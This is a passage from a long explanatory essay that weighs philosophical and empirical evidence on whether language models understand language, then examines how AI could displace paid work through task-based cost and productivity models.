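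A critic may therefore reject Searle's sense of "understanding" as untestable. If two systems behave alike in every possible situation and only one of them "really" understands, the difference has no effect on anything we use language for. Wright, who takes this view, says that if Searle makes consciousness a requirement, he protects his argument from any possible counterargument, and that it would be better to ask which kinds of information processing a model shares with the brain. This would help considerably, because researchers can answer questions about competence by testing models on new cases or examining how they work.

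A critic who says that no evidence bears on understanding in Searle's sense can't also say that language models have proved him wrong, because exam results then can't show that models understand in that sense. The critic also has to account for our own experience, in which the difference between understanding and appearing to understand seems real. A singer can learn an Italian aria by sound and perform it so well that Italian speakers notice nothing wrong. She knows without being tested that she doesn't understand the words.

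## Imitation and understanding in language models

Critics often say that a language model "merely imitates" understanding. If so, it must do so differently from a singer who has learned an Italian aria by sound, because she can't answer a question in Italian, while the model can answer questions that nobody has asked before. The critics may mean that the model repeats answers from an enormous store, that it arranges words without any connection to the things they stand for, or that it reaches good answers by the wrong kind of process. These claims need different evidence, since one could be true of a model while the others are false.

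Imitation also has a more literal sense, in which a machine passes for a person. Researchers can test this directly.

### Passing for a person

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 people to play Turing's game. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time and had five minutes to decide which was the person. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when it was instructed to adopt a certain persona. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same persona, in 56% of its games, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

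The persona GPT-4.5 played was an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, used a little slang, usually answered in fewer than five words and didn't know much about the world. With only a brief instruction to seem human, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its Turing test games. Its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same with and without the persona, so they can't explain why it won more often with it. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that looks for words such as "father" in what the user types and returns a stock reply, won 23%. GPT-4o, which can pass medical exams, won 21% without the persona. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

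Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's Turing test made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a real person. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems and isn't a direct test of intelligence. They also argue that tricks of style can't fully explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. But the median game lasted only eight messages, and small talk that brief doesn't require much understanding.

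Turing didn't make five minutes a condition of passing, either. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the figure comes from his prediction, and that his criterion was whether interrogators went wrong as often with a machine as with a man imitating a woman. The 2025 result seems to hold in other settings. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports on 36 games in which Finnish language and culture were expected to give a model away, but the judges' final verdicts were right 47% of the time and wrong 44%.

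A longer test with expert judges would measure competence much better. The philosopher Ned Block argued that even a perfect score on such a test wouldn't show that a machine was intelligent.

### A machine that looks up every answer

The giant look-up table that Tim Maudlin uses against the case for AGI is an old idea. The best-known version is in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981). Block considers the very large but finite set of strings of sentences that people could type in an hour. A large team of programmers picks out every string that reads as a conversation in which one side speaks sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They then store these strings in a machine.

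When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine narrows the list to conversations that begin with all three lines and repeats the process. It replies sensibly to anything the judge could type, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because programmers thought of its replies, including any clever puns, in advance.

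Block argues against the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He says the machine has this capacity but no intelligence, so the view is false, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we stop crediting him with brilliance once we learn his method. Block would accept that Martians who think quite differently from us can be intelligent, since his argument needs only one kind of process that rules intelligence out.

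In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami (2005) replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block had considered the objection that a table finished last year contains nothing about this week's news, and answered that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either. That seems right about knowledge, but a castaway can learn the news from the judge and reason about it in ways nobody planned. The table can match this only if, as the thought experiment assumes, its programmers have already written down every possible piece of news and every sensible response to it.

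Block knew that nobody could build the machine. He roughly guessed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and estimated that for an hour's conversation of 100 sentences the machine would have to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argued that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. The numbers matter much more to the question of whether real language models work this way.

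Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of different prompts exactly 100 tokens long is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

A very large model has around 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Even if each parameter held a complete answer, the model would have answers to only one in 10⁴⁵⁸ prompts. Most of these prompts are gibberish that no user would type, so a fairer count uses Block's figure for meaningful sentences. A hundred tokens is enough for about four 20-word sentences, which gives roughly 10⁶⁰ prompts, still 10⁴⁸ times the number of parameters. The model can't have stored answers to more than a tiny fraction of these prompts, so it must work out answers to the rest from something more general.

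The calculation rules out a complete table, but it doesn't show how good the model's rules are or that the model understands anything. A pocket calculator uses a few rules to do far more sums than it could store. Block describes a smaller machine that combines a modest number of stored conversations with ELIZA's tricks, and thinks it might do as well as most people in a long and boring test. A language model could similarly have memorised common passages and use shallow rules to fill the gaps between them.

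The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought that the task of intelligence was to avoid searching through an exploding number of possibilities. Someone could therefore revise the definition that Block attacked to say that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without such an explosion. Language models might meet this definition, but Block's giant table wouldn't. Block replies that anyone who adds this condition has accepted his conclusion, because the condition concerns what happens inside the machine.

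### The octopus and the parrot

The second charge is that models handle only the form of language. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made it in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

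The octopus handles everyday chat well because it has seen plenty of it. Then A describes a new invention, a catapult for coconuts, and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it can probably get away with praising the idea. Later, an angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has no idea what to suggest. For Bender and Koller, meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system that learns from form alone cannot learn this relation.

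A year later, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave the charge its famous name when they called a language model a "stochastic" (involving chance) parrot. They described it as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning".

The octopus story combines a prediction about competence with a claim about meaning. The prediction was that a system trained only on form would fail in new situations. GPT-2, a model from 2019, did give useless replies when Bender and Koller sent it the message about the bear. Current models give sensible ones, and their success at unfamiliar games and open mathematical problems is much harder to explain away. Models have read survival manuals, while the octopus had only heard two people chatting, but this difference doesn't rescue the prediction,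 because a manual is also only form to a system that has never seen a bear. If a model can learn from a manual how to advise someone fending off a bear with a stick, then a system can be competent without experiencing the things words refer to.

Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would still not know what "coconut" refers to, however good its advice. Their position is close to Searle's, but they limit it to systems trained on form alone. They allow that a system might learn some meaning from data that connects words to the world, such as pictures with captions. Most leading models now learn from images as well as text, and many also learn by acting, for example by writing a program and checking whether it runs. The argument doesn't cover these models, so a critic needs a further argument that pictures and actions don't help.

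### How words could be about things

Philosophers call the missing connection grounding. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five senses of the word and argue that the central one is referential grounding, in which an internal state stands for a particular thing in the world. They use a state's causal history to explain what it represents, much as biologists use history to explain what an organ is for. A heart's function is to pump blood because hearts exist today as a result of pumping blood in the past. On this account, a state inside a model could represent Paris if training kept it because it helped the model get facts about Paris right.

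Predicting text alone doesn't obviously provide such a history, since it rewards the most likely next word whether or not the sentence is true. In training on human feedback, by contrast, people compare a model's answers with what they know about the world and reward the accurate ones, so the facts help determine which internal states training preserves. Mollo and Millière think that this can give some models referential grounding, and that models may gain it in limited areas even without human feedback.

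They don't think cameras or robot bodies are necessary or sufficient. A camera gives the network more numbers, which may tend to occur alongside certain words. But that is just another pattern, and it doesn't establish that the model has made a mistake when it calls a coconut a melon. A history in which training corrected such mistakes might establish that.

People, too, can refer to things they know only through words. Someone who has heard of quarks only in a pub quiz still refers to quarks when she uses the word, because she picked it up from people who ultimately got it from physicists. She understands almost nothing about quarks, so being able to refer to something doesn't guarantee much understanding of it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that Mollo and Millière decline to say whether models understand language, and raises the question of what their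 kind of grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. It does count against the charge that models are parrots with no connection to meaning at all. But it has a weakness, because the people who rate models' answers sometimes reward what sounds true.

### What happens inside a model

If the process that produces an answer matters, as Block argued, researchers should study that process in language models. This is difficult because models learn it during training instead of having it written by programmers. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, acknowledges that developers don't understand how their models do most of what they do. Researchers in the field of interpretability are trying to find out.

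Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The units of a network are hard to interpret because each often seems to do several unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network that imitates the original but uses 30 million "features", most of them inactive at any moment. They labelled features by looking at the text that activated them; one group might respond to mentions of Texas and another to capital cities. The researchers then traced which features activated which others as the model produced an answer.

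In one example, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". This intermediate step suggests that the model had not simply memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". To check this, the researchers intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

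The replacement is the most convincing part. An entry in Block's table that links the Dallas sentence to "Austin" has no part that stands for Texas, so nobody could swap one state for another and get the right new capital. The model can combine separate pieces of information, which is one way to answer more questions than it could store answers for. The trace also showed a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. So the model was both reasoning and using a memorised association, and we couldn't tell from a correct answer alone which had mattered more.

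A second example concerns planning. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Although models produce one token at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed these and activated a feature for "green" at that point, they changed the probability of the line's last word. The same intervention had no effect at other points in the text. "It just predicts the next word" is a poor description of this process, because the model was already using a word several steps away.

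The evidence comes from selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Even in the successful cases, the substitute network captures only part of what the original does. The examples show that a model sometimes reasons in steps and plans ahead, which refutes the claim that models never do. But we can't infer from them how often a model does so in a task such as drafting a contract.

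The results also don't show that the model knows, in Searle's sense, what Texas is. The man in the room could do all the multiplications that make up the Texas step, and "Texas" would still be a label that researchers had attached to some of them. The experiment weakens Searle's claim that an observer could just as well read the symbols as stock prices, since that reading wouldn't have predicted "Sacramento". But for Searle, a symbol can play the right role in a calculation without having meaning, and no trace of the calculation could refute this.

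### Models that can define a concept but not use it

Some of the strongest evidence that language models lack understanding comes from failures of competence. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplies a word that doesn't rhyme, and when asked whether the word rhymes, it answers no. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were fronts with nothing behind them.

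The study explains formally why this matters for exams. Let X be all the possible examples and definitions relevant to a concept. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that marks each item in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways, and the set Fₕ contains these misunderstandings and f*. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every human misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions, S, a keystone, meaning that f* is the only interpretation in Fₕ that marks every item in S correctly.

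A model's possible interpretations form another set, Fₗ. If Fₗ contains misunderstandings that people never have, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong concept. This restates the argument from exams and makes its hidden premise about people explicit.

To test for such failures, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They then had to say whether an example fitted the concept, produce an example themselves, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit. Among concepts that the models had defined correctly, the "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate for that task to make 1 mean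 no better than chance. The models got just over a quarter of the classifications wrong and failed the other two tasks about 40% of the time.

Those are bad results for models that had just given the right definition. But the study didn't measure how people do on the same tasks. It relied on examples of errors that the researchers thought nobody who understood the concept would make. A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition is doubtful evidence of understanding even in humans. It still grants that people would probably make fewer errors than the models did. Some questions also seem open to dispute. For the psychology examples, experts labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a model could understand a bias but disagree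 with the experts about whether a stranger had shown it.

Mancoridis and colleagues partly addressed the worry about definitions by also requiring correct answers to some classification questions before crediting a model with a concept. This helped only a little. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten more questions correctly. A model that was right 90% of the time would get ten in a row only 35% of the time.

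They also asked whether models had consistent but mistaken concepts or contradicted themselves. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so less than 2% of the time, and the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 about 2%. The reasoning models were more consistent, but a consistent model can still be wrong. R1 did worse than its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, at editing examples and about the same at producing them.

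### Do newer models still do this?

All of those models are now old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test on the leading models of late 2026. Related tests suggest that the gap between knowing and doing has narrowed but not disappeared.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well language models judge whether answers are acceptable with how well they list acceptable answers. On one type of problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing, and Opus 0.08 lower. Both had a large gap between judging and listing on programming tasks. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning, so the results probably understate what the models can do in normal use.

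*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) also tested 15 models on 400 scenarios about people whose circumstances limit their choices. Every model was better at comprehending the person's situation than at reasoning about what the person could do in it. The average drop was 24%, but it ranged from 28% to 37% for the four weakest models and was only 5% for the best, GPT-6.1-sol. Because the drop shrinks so much as models improve, it looks more like ordinary incompetence than a permanent feature of language models.

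A language model can understand a concept and still fail to apply it. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gives an example in which models had to write a passage whose later sentences mirrored the lengths of the earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out the structure, wrote a draft, counted the words and revised it, but two of its three pairs of sentences were off by one word. The paper describes this as a problem of execution. An older Llama model got full marks by copying its first three sentences in reverse order, so the scores alone would suggest that it understood the task better than Claude did.

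*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) is the study that best combines behaviour with evidence from inside the models. It uses puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to new grids. The 1,600 puzzles are based on 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count", and each puzzle has ten new grids. The best model overall, Qwen3.5-27B from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A student who had worked out the rule should be able to apply it to all ten grids, apart from the odd slip.

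Random slips can't explain those figures, though. A model with the same 63% chance on every grid would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. The best result was far higher, so models seem to have grasped some rules reliably and others poorly or not at all. Mondorf and colleagues found that puzzles with the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, had similar internal representations even when they looked very different. Puzzles that shared a more abstract idea, such as "inside and outside", were less likely to be grouped together. So the models had formed real abstractions, but not always the ones people would use. The study tested only models that anyone can download, which are weaker than the best commercial ones.

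### Competence and mental states

These experiments measure understanding as competence, which varies by degree and by subject. Evidence about a model's inner workings is also relevant, because a model that represents Texas separately is more likely to handle an unfamiliar question about Texas than one that has memorised a sentence. On this evidence, current models understand a great deal, but less reliably than their best answers suggest.

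Understanding, as a mental state, and competence can each exist without the other. Searle's man is supposed to have the competence without the mental state, and a paralysed person may follow a conversation without being able to respond. Neither a passed exam nor a potemkin can therefore show whether a model has the mental state. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes over models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which is why new test results rarely end these disputes.

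In *Going Whole Hog*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) go furthest in attributing mental states to models, arguing that models such as ChatGPT understand, know, believe, want and intend things. They start from what the models do in conversation and argue that we make best sense of it by attributing all these states together. They reject the inference that a model can't believe anything because it is "just" a next-word predictor, since an equally unflattering description of neurons would rule out human beliefs. When critics list things that models lack, such as a body or grounding, they reply that models do have them or that having a mind doesn't require them. They often point to the variety of human abilities, since we don't deny that people who can't see or move have beliefs.

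*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) raises a problem for this starting point. People tend to treat chatbots as human, and this affects their judgments about them, so our natural description of a chatbot as believing something may reflect that tendency more than the chatbot itself. ELIZA's users also treated it as human. But a description can still be justified if it helps us predict what a system will do in new situations. Attributing beliefs to ELIZA doesn't help us predict its replies after the first few exchanges, whereas saying that a model "knows" that Dallas is in Texas helps us predict its answers to many other questions.

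Cappelen and Dever think language models have real beliefs and desires, not just competence, but they deliberately make no claim about whether models are conscious. Searle ties meaning to the possibility of consciousness, so for him this leaves out the most important part. The disagreement is therefore partly about which state to call understanding. It is also partly substantive, because Cappelen and Dever deny that a mind needs any form of what Searle would call intrinsic intentionality that models lack.

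The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein are usually placed on this side of the debate, but they are more cautious than that suggests. They think a thinker needs internal representations of the world, and that the interpretability evidence shows models have them. On many theories, a thinker also needs stable dispositions to act on its beliefs and desires. They find the evidence for these inconclusive, though models' behaviour in strategic games gives some support. This more cautious view seems to fit GPT-4.5's performance in the Turing test better, because if one instruction can make the model act like a bored teenager, it is hard to say which of its apparent desires are its own.

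*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also takes a middle position. It examines two common arguments against attributing minds to language models, that their abilities are fragile and that their behaviour can be explained in other terms, and argues that neither fully succeeds. It accepts attributing beliefs and knowledge to models when these words carry few metaphysical commitments, but advises much more caution about consciousness.

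Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, recommended restraint in how people describe language models in a paper he first circulated in 2022. When we ask a model which country lies south of Rwanda, he says, we are asking which words are likely to come next in text of that kind. Knowing that "Burundi" is the likely continuation isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He doesn't deny that models are useful or that they can do what looks like reasoning. But he worries that words such as "knows" and "believes" carry expectations that we learned from living among other people, and that a model may not meet.

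Shanahan has a more demanding idea of belief than Cappelen and Dever do, but a less private one than Searle does. He thinks nothing fully counts as a belief about the world unless its holder can revise it in response to evidence from the world. A model that only continues text can't gather that evidence. Shanahan distinguishes this bare model from larger systems built around it, and thinks the case for using words like "belief" grows as a system gains ways to perceive and act. An agent that runs a program, gets an error and corrects the faulty line goes some way towards meeting his condition, though Searle would say that the error message is just more symbols.

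## Whether work can be displaced without understanding

A firm that wants a faulty program fixed doesn't have to settle the dispute between Shanahan and Searle. It needs the program to run. If most employers are in that position, a language model could take over a lot of paid work whether or not it understands anything. The argument from output, as we can call it, runs as follows:

1. Employers choose between a worker and a machine by comparing the quality, reliability and price of what each produces.
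2. Once we have fixed how a system behaves, its having or lacking the mental state of understanding makes no further difference to what it produces.
3. So understanding, as a mental state, makes no difference to whether a machine displaces workers.

The argument doesn't predict that language models will displace many people. It says only that the answer doesn't depend on whether they have minds.

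Machines have already displaced human work without understanding it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Turing wrote programs in English during the Second World War for "computers", who were then people. They could carry out the steps without knowing what the programs were for. Electronic machines later took over this kind of work. Searle says that his adding machine understands "exactly nothing", and hardly anyone disagrees, but adding machines still did work that firms had paid clerks to do.

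### Does understanding add anything to the output?

Searle's own story supports the second premise. He grants that the man in the room gives answers as good as a native speaker's, so a customer paying for answers in Chinese would be equally well served by either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a case in which machines use language as well as people do in all contexts, but people still conclude from a thought experiment that the machines don't "really" understand. Real understanding would then be "undetectable, causally inert, and irrelevant".

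That remark is conditional, and according to the encyclopedia, the chatbots it discusses don't meet the condition. An employer can accept a system that falls well short of it. A firm that needs washing-machine manuals translated wants a system that translates them as well as its translator does, and has no reason to care how well the system would do at unrelated tasks, such as comforting a widow.

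"Causally inert" is also a stronger claim than the argument needs. The argument requires only that a machine can produce the same output without understanding. Searle thinks understanding does a great deal in people, since he answers questions about the English story by knowing what it is about. Similarly, a quartz watch can keep the same time as a clockwork watch without a spring, but the spring still drives the clockwork watch.

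The room also shows that two systems can be alike in understanding and have very different effects on jobs. A man running a language model by hand would be far too slow to threaten any translator's job, while a data centre running the same program might take over a translator's entire workload. Both systems produce understanding if strong AI is true and this is the right program, and neither does so by running it if Searle is right. Either way, their economic effects differ because of speed and cost.

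The weak point is the phrase "once we have fixed how a system behaves", because no employer sees everything a system will ever do. We take a person's good grasp of a subject as a sign that they will cope with the next case, and a similar sign would be very valuable for machines. But nobody can observe Searle's kind of understanding apart from a machine's behaviour and internal workings, so an employer has to rely on those anyway. Understanding in the other sense, competence on unfamiliar tasks, matters a great deal to displacement.

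### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually analyse tasks instead of whole jobs. The leading version of this approach comes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the example of a company that makes and sells shirts. The company has to decide whether to give each task, such as design, knitting, accounting or sales, to people, software or robots.

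The choice for a single task comes down to cost. Suppose that a worker who earns w an hour completes a units of the task in that time, while a machine that costs r an hour completes b units. The firm uses the machine if

r / b < w / a

which means that a unit of work costs less when the machine does it. The model has terms for wages, the cost of machines and the productivity of each. It has no variable for understanding. If understanding makes a worker better at a task, the benefit is already in a, and if a machine does well without it, that is already in b.

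Automation affects the demand for labour in opposing ways. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over tasks that people did. Automation also lowers costs, which can raise demand for labour through the productivity effect. If shirts become cheaper to make, the company may sell more and need more people for the tasks that machines don't do. Firms may also create new tasks that suit people better than machines. In the model, automation always reduces the share of output that goes to workers, but employment and wages can still rise if the other effects outweigh displacement.

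A language model can displace most of a group of workers or none of them, depending on demand, even if its understanding of the work stays the same. Suppose five translators each spend 80% of their time on first drafts and 20% on checking, and their agency gives the drafting to a language model. The remaining checking would fill one person's week, so the agency needs only one translator if the number of documents stays the same. If lower prices bring in five times as many documents, it needs all five again.

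Wages also depend on which tasks the machine takes over. With satellite navigation, taxi drivers no longer needed to know a city's streets, and their pay fell. Proofreaders' wages rose, Thompson (2026) explains in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, because software took over their routine checks and the remaining work required more expertise.

### So-so automation

In the task model, a mediocre machine can be worse for workers than an excellent one. Suppose a task costs $20 when a worker does it. A machine that does it for $19 and one that does it for $2 both displace the worker. The $19 machine saves the firm only $1, which is too little to cut prices much or pay for new hiring, while the $2 machine saves $18, some of which may turn into demand for other people's work.

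Acemoglu and Restrepo call technology of the first sort "so-so". In Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, Acemoglu gives self-checkout tills and airlines' automated phone menus as examples. Few customers like either, and at a self-checkout shoppers do the cashier's work. These systems cut a firm's costs slightly and displace its workers, but give it no reason to hire more people or raise wages.

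A chatbot could replace call-centre staff even if it doesn't understand customers' complaints. It only has to be good enough that the company saves more money by using it than it loses by annoying customers.

### When is the machine cheaper?

For most office work, the price of the machine is only part of its cost. Someone may have to check the output, and some errors will get through. A firm that counts all of this will choose the machine when

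p + c + eₘL < w + eₕL

where p is the machine's price for one piece of work, c is the cost of checking it, w is the worker's cost, and L is the average loss from an error. The error rates are eₘ for the machine, after checking, and eₕ for the worker.

In a hypothetical case, a worker charges $200 for a report and makes a serious error in 2% of reports. A language model produces the same kind of report for $2. Checking it costs $60 of a person's time, and 5% of the checked reports still contain a serious error.

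| Loss per error | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $200 + $20 = $220 | $2 + $60 + $50 = $112 |
| $4,600 | $200 + $92 = $292 | $2 + $60 + $230 = $292 |
| $10,000 | $200 + $200 = $400 | $2 + $60 + $500 = $562 |

If each error costs $1,000, the machine costs about half as much as the worker, even though it makes more than twice as many mistakes. At $10,000 per error, the worker is cheaper. Making the model free would then save only $2 of the machine's $562 total, but cutting its error rate from 5% to 3% would lower the total to $362 and make it cheaper than the worker.

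The calculation changes if someone else bears most of the loss. Suppose each error costs $10,000, but the firm pays only $1,000 and its customers bear the rest. The firm then faces the figures in the first row, so it chooses the machine. It saves $108 a report, but the firm and its customers together lose $162.

Real firms face similar calculations. In research by Thompson's group at MIT, experienced workers made more than 60,000 assessments of AI output on over 6,000 text-based tasks. The best models produced work that was usable without changes about two-thirds of the time. A model with that success rate could always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others, and a firm that knew which were which could skip most of the checking. Or the model might fail at every kind of task a third of the time, and someone would have to read everything. Thompson says that getting from "usually right"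 to "reliably right" is often the most expensive step.

Whether a system is worth its cost also depends on how many times a firm will use it. If setup costs F and the firm uses the system n times, setup adds F/n to the cost of each use. Thompson compares a factory that bakes more than 70 million loaves a year with a corner bakery. A camera system that spots spoiled ingredients might pay for itself in the factory, but the bakery would never recover the cost. Language models have lowered setup costs because a firm can rent a general-purpose model by the token instead of building its own.

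### Acemoglu's forecast

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) uses the same reasoning to forecast how much AI would raise a whole economy's total factor productivity over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. When some tasks become cheaper, the economy's gain is roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the saving on them.

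MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out his inputs. Tasks that AI could affect account for 20% of GDP, and firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of them. The average saving is 27%, which he applies only to labour's share of the cost, 53.5%. Multiplying these together gives

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

or a gain of 0.66% over the whole decade.

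In the same year, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068

Their gain of 6.8% is ten times Acemoglu's, although none of their inputs is more than three times his. The inputs are multiplied together, so moderate differences in each produce a very large difference in the result.

Acemoglu's 23% now looks like the most doubtful of his inputs. It comes from an earlier study by Thompson's group of about 1,000 computer-vision tasks, such as looking for spoiled ingredients. At the costs of the time, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for the whole set, mainly because each system was expensive to build. That barrier is much lower for language models, so the share of tasks worth automating with them may well be higher. The formula also counts only savings on existing tasks, leaving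 out anything the economy might gain from new ones.

Other critics have pointed out that the forecast is unusual. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* contrasts it with the immense effects that many other academic economists expect. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares it with projections by Goldman Sachs, the OECD and others, and describes the sceptics' future as barely different from the present. But an unusual forecast isn't necessarily wrong, and larger forecasts have had to be lowered too. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used 100,000 conversations to estimate that Claude speeds up tasks by about 80%. Claude itself judged how long each task would have taken without it. The company extrapolated this to a rise of 1.8 percentage points a year in American labour productivity growth.

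Anthropic later halved its forecast of AI productivity gains, because the first version hadn't allowed for tasks at which Claude fails. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, when software sent the requests, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five. In conversations, where people can correct Claude along the way, success fell much more slowly as tasks got longer. Errors and the work of checking for them therefore reduce the gains across a national economy as well.

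More recent work gives a range instead of a single number. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled three possible paths to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, with displaced workers having to look for jobs in other occupations. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI does 4% of the economy's tasks in the modest scenario, and unemployment barely changes. In the middle scenario, AI does 12% of tasks and unemployment reaches 4.6%. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly a third, mostly by replacing people, and unemployment reaches almost 12%. The MIT Stone Center puts the corresponding productivity gains at 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%.

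In June 2026 Acemoglu still expected a gain of only about 0.55% over ten years, with firms profitably automating about 5% of tasks in the near term, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. He added that really huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI". His complaint is about the models' abilities, not about whether they are strong AI. He thinks they can't read a room or connect ideas from distant fields, and that they are unreliable in complex professional work. Someone could therefore dispute his forecast without deciding whether a model has a mind.

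### Buyers who want a person

Buyers of some services care who or what provides them, but the argument from output has so far relied on the assumption that buyers care only about the product. People pay more for a concert than for a recording, even though the recording may sound better. If a client wants a counsellor who feels sympathy for her, a machine that says the same words without feeling sympathy hasn't supplied the same service.

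People often prefer a language model's writing when they don't know the source. In one study, health professionals compared answers by doctors and a chatbot to 195 medical questions from an online forum. Without knowing who wrote which, they preferred the chatbot's answers in 78.6% of evaluations. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* points out that the chatbot's answers were also much longer. Most research of this kind relies on outside raters' opinions of written text, so it shows that models can write sympathetic messages, which is a small part of caring for a patient over several years.

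People respond better to AI-written replies when they believe a person wrote them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received replies. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The effect came mostly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and it shrank when people suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

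An AI's better wording can make up for people knowing that an AI wrote it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people felt more heard when they thought a human had replied, whether or not one had. But the AI's replies were better, so when people knew the true source, they felt equally heard by the AI and by humans.

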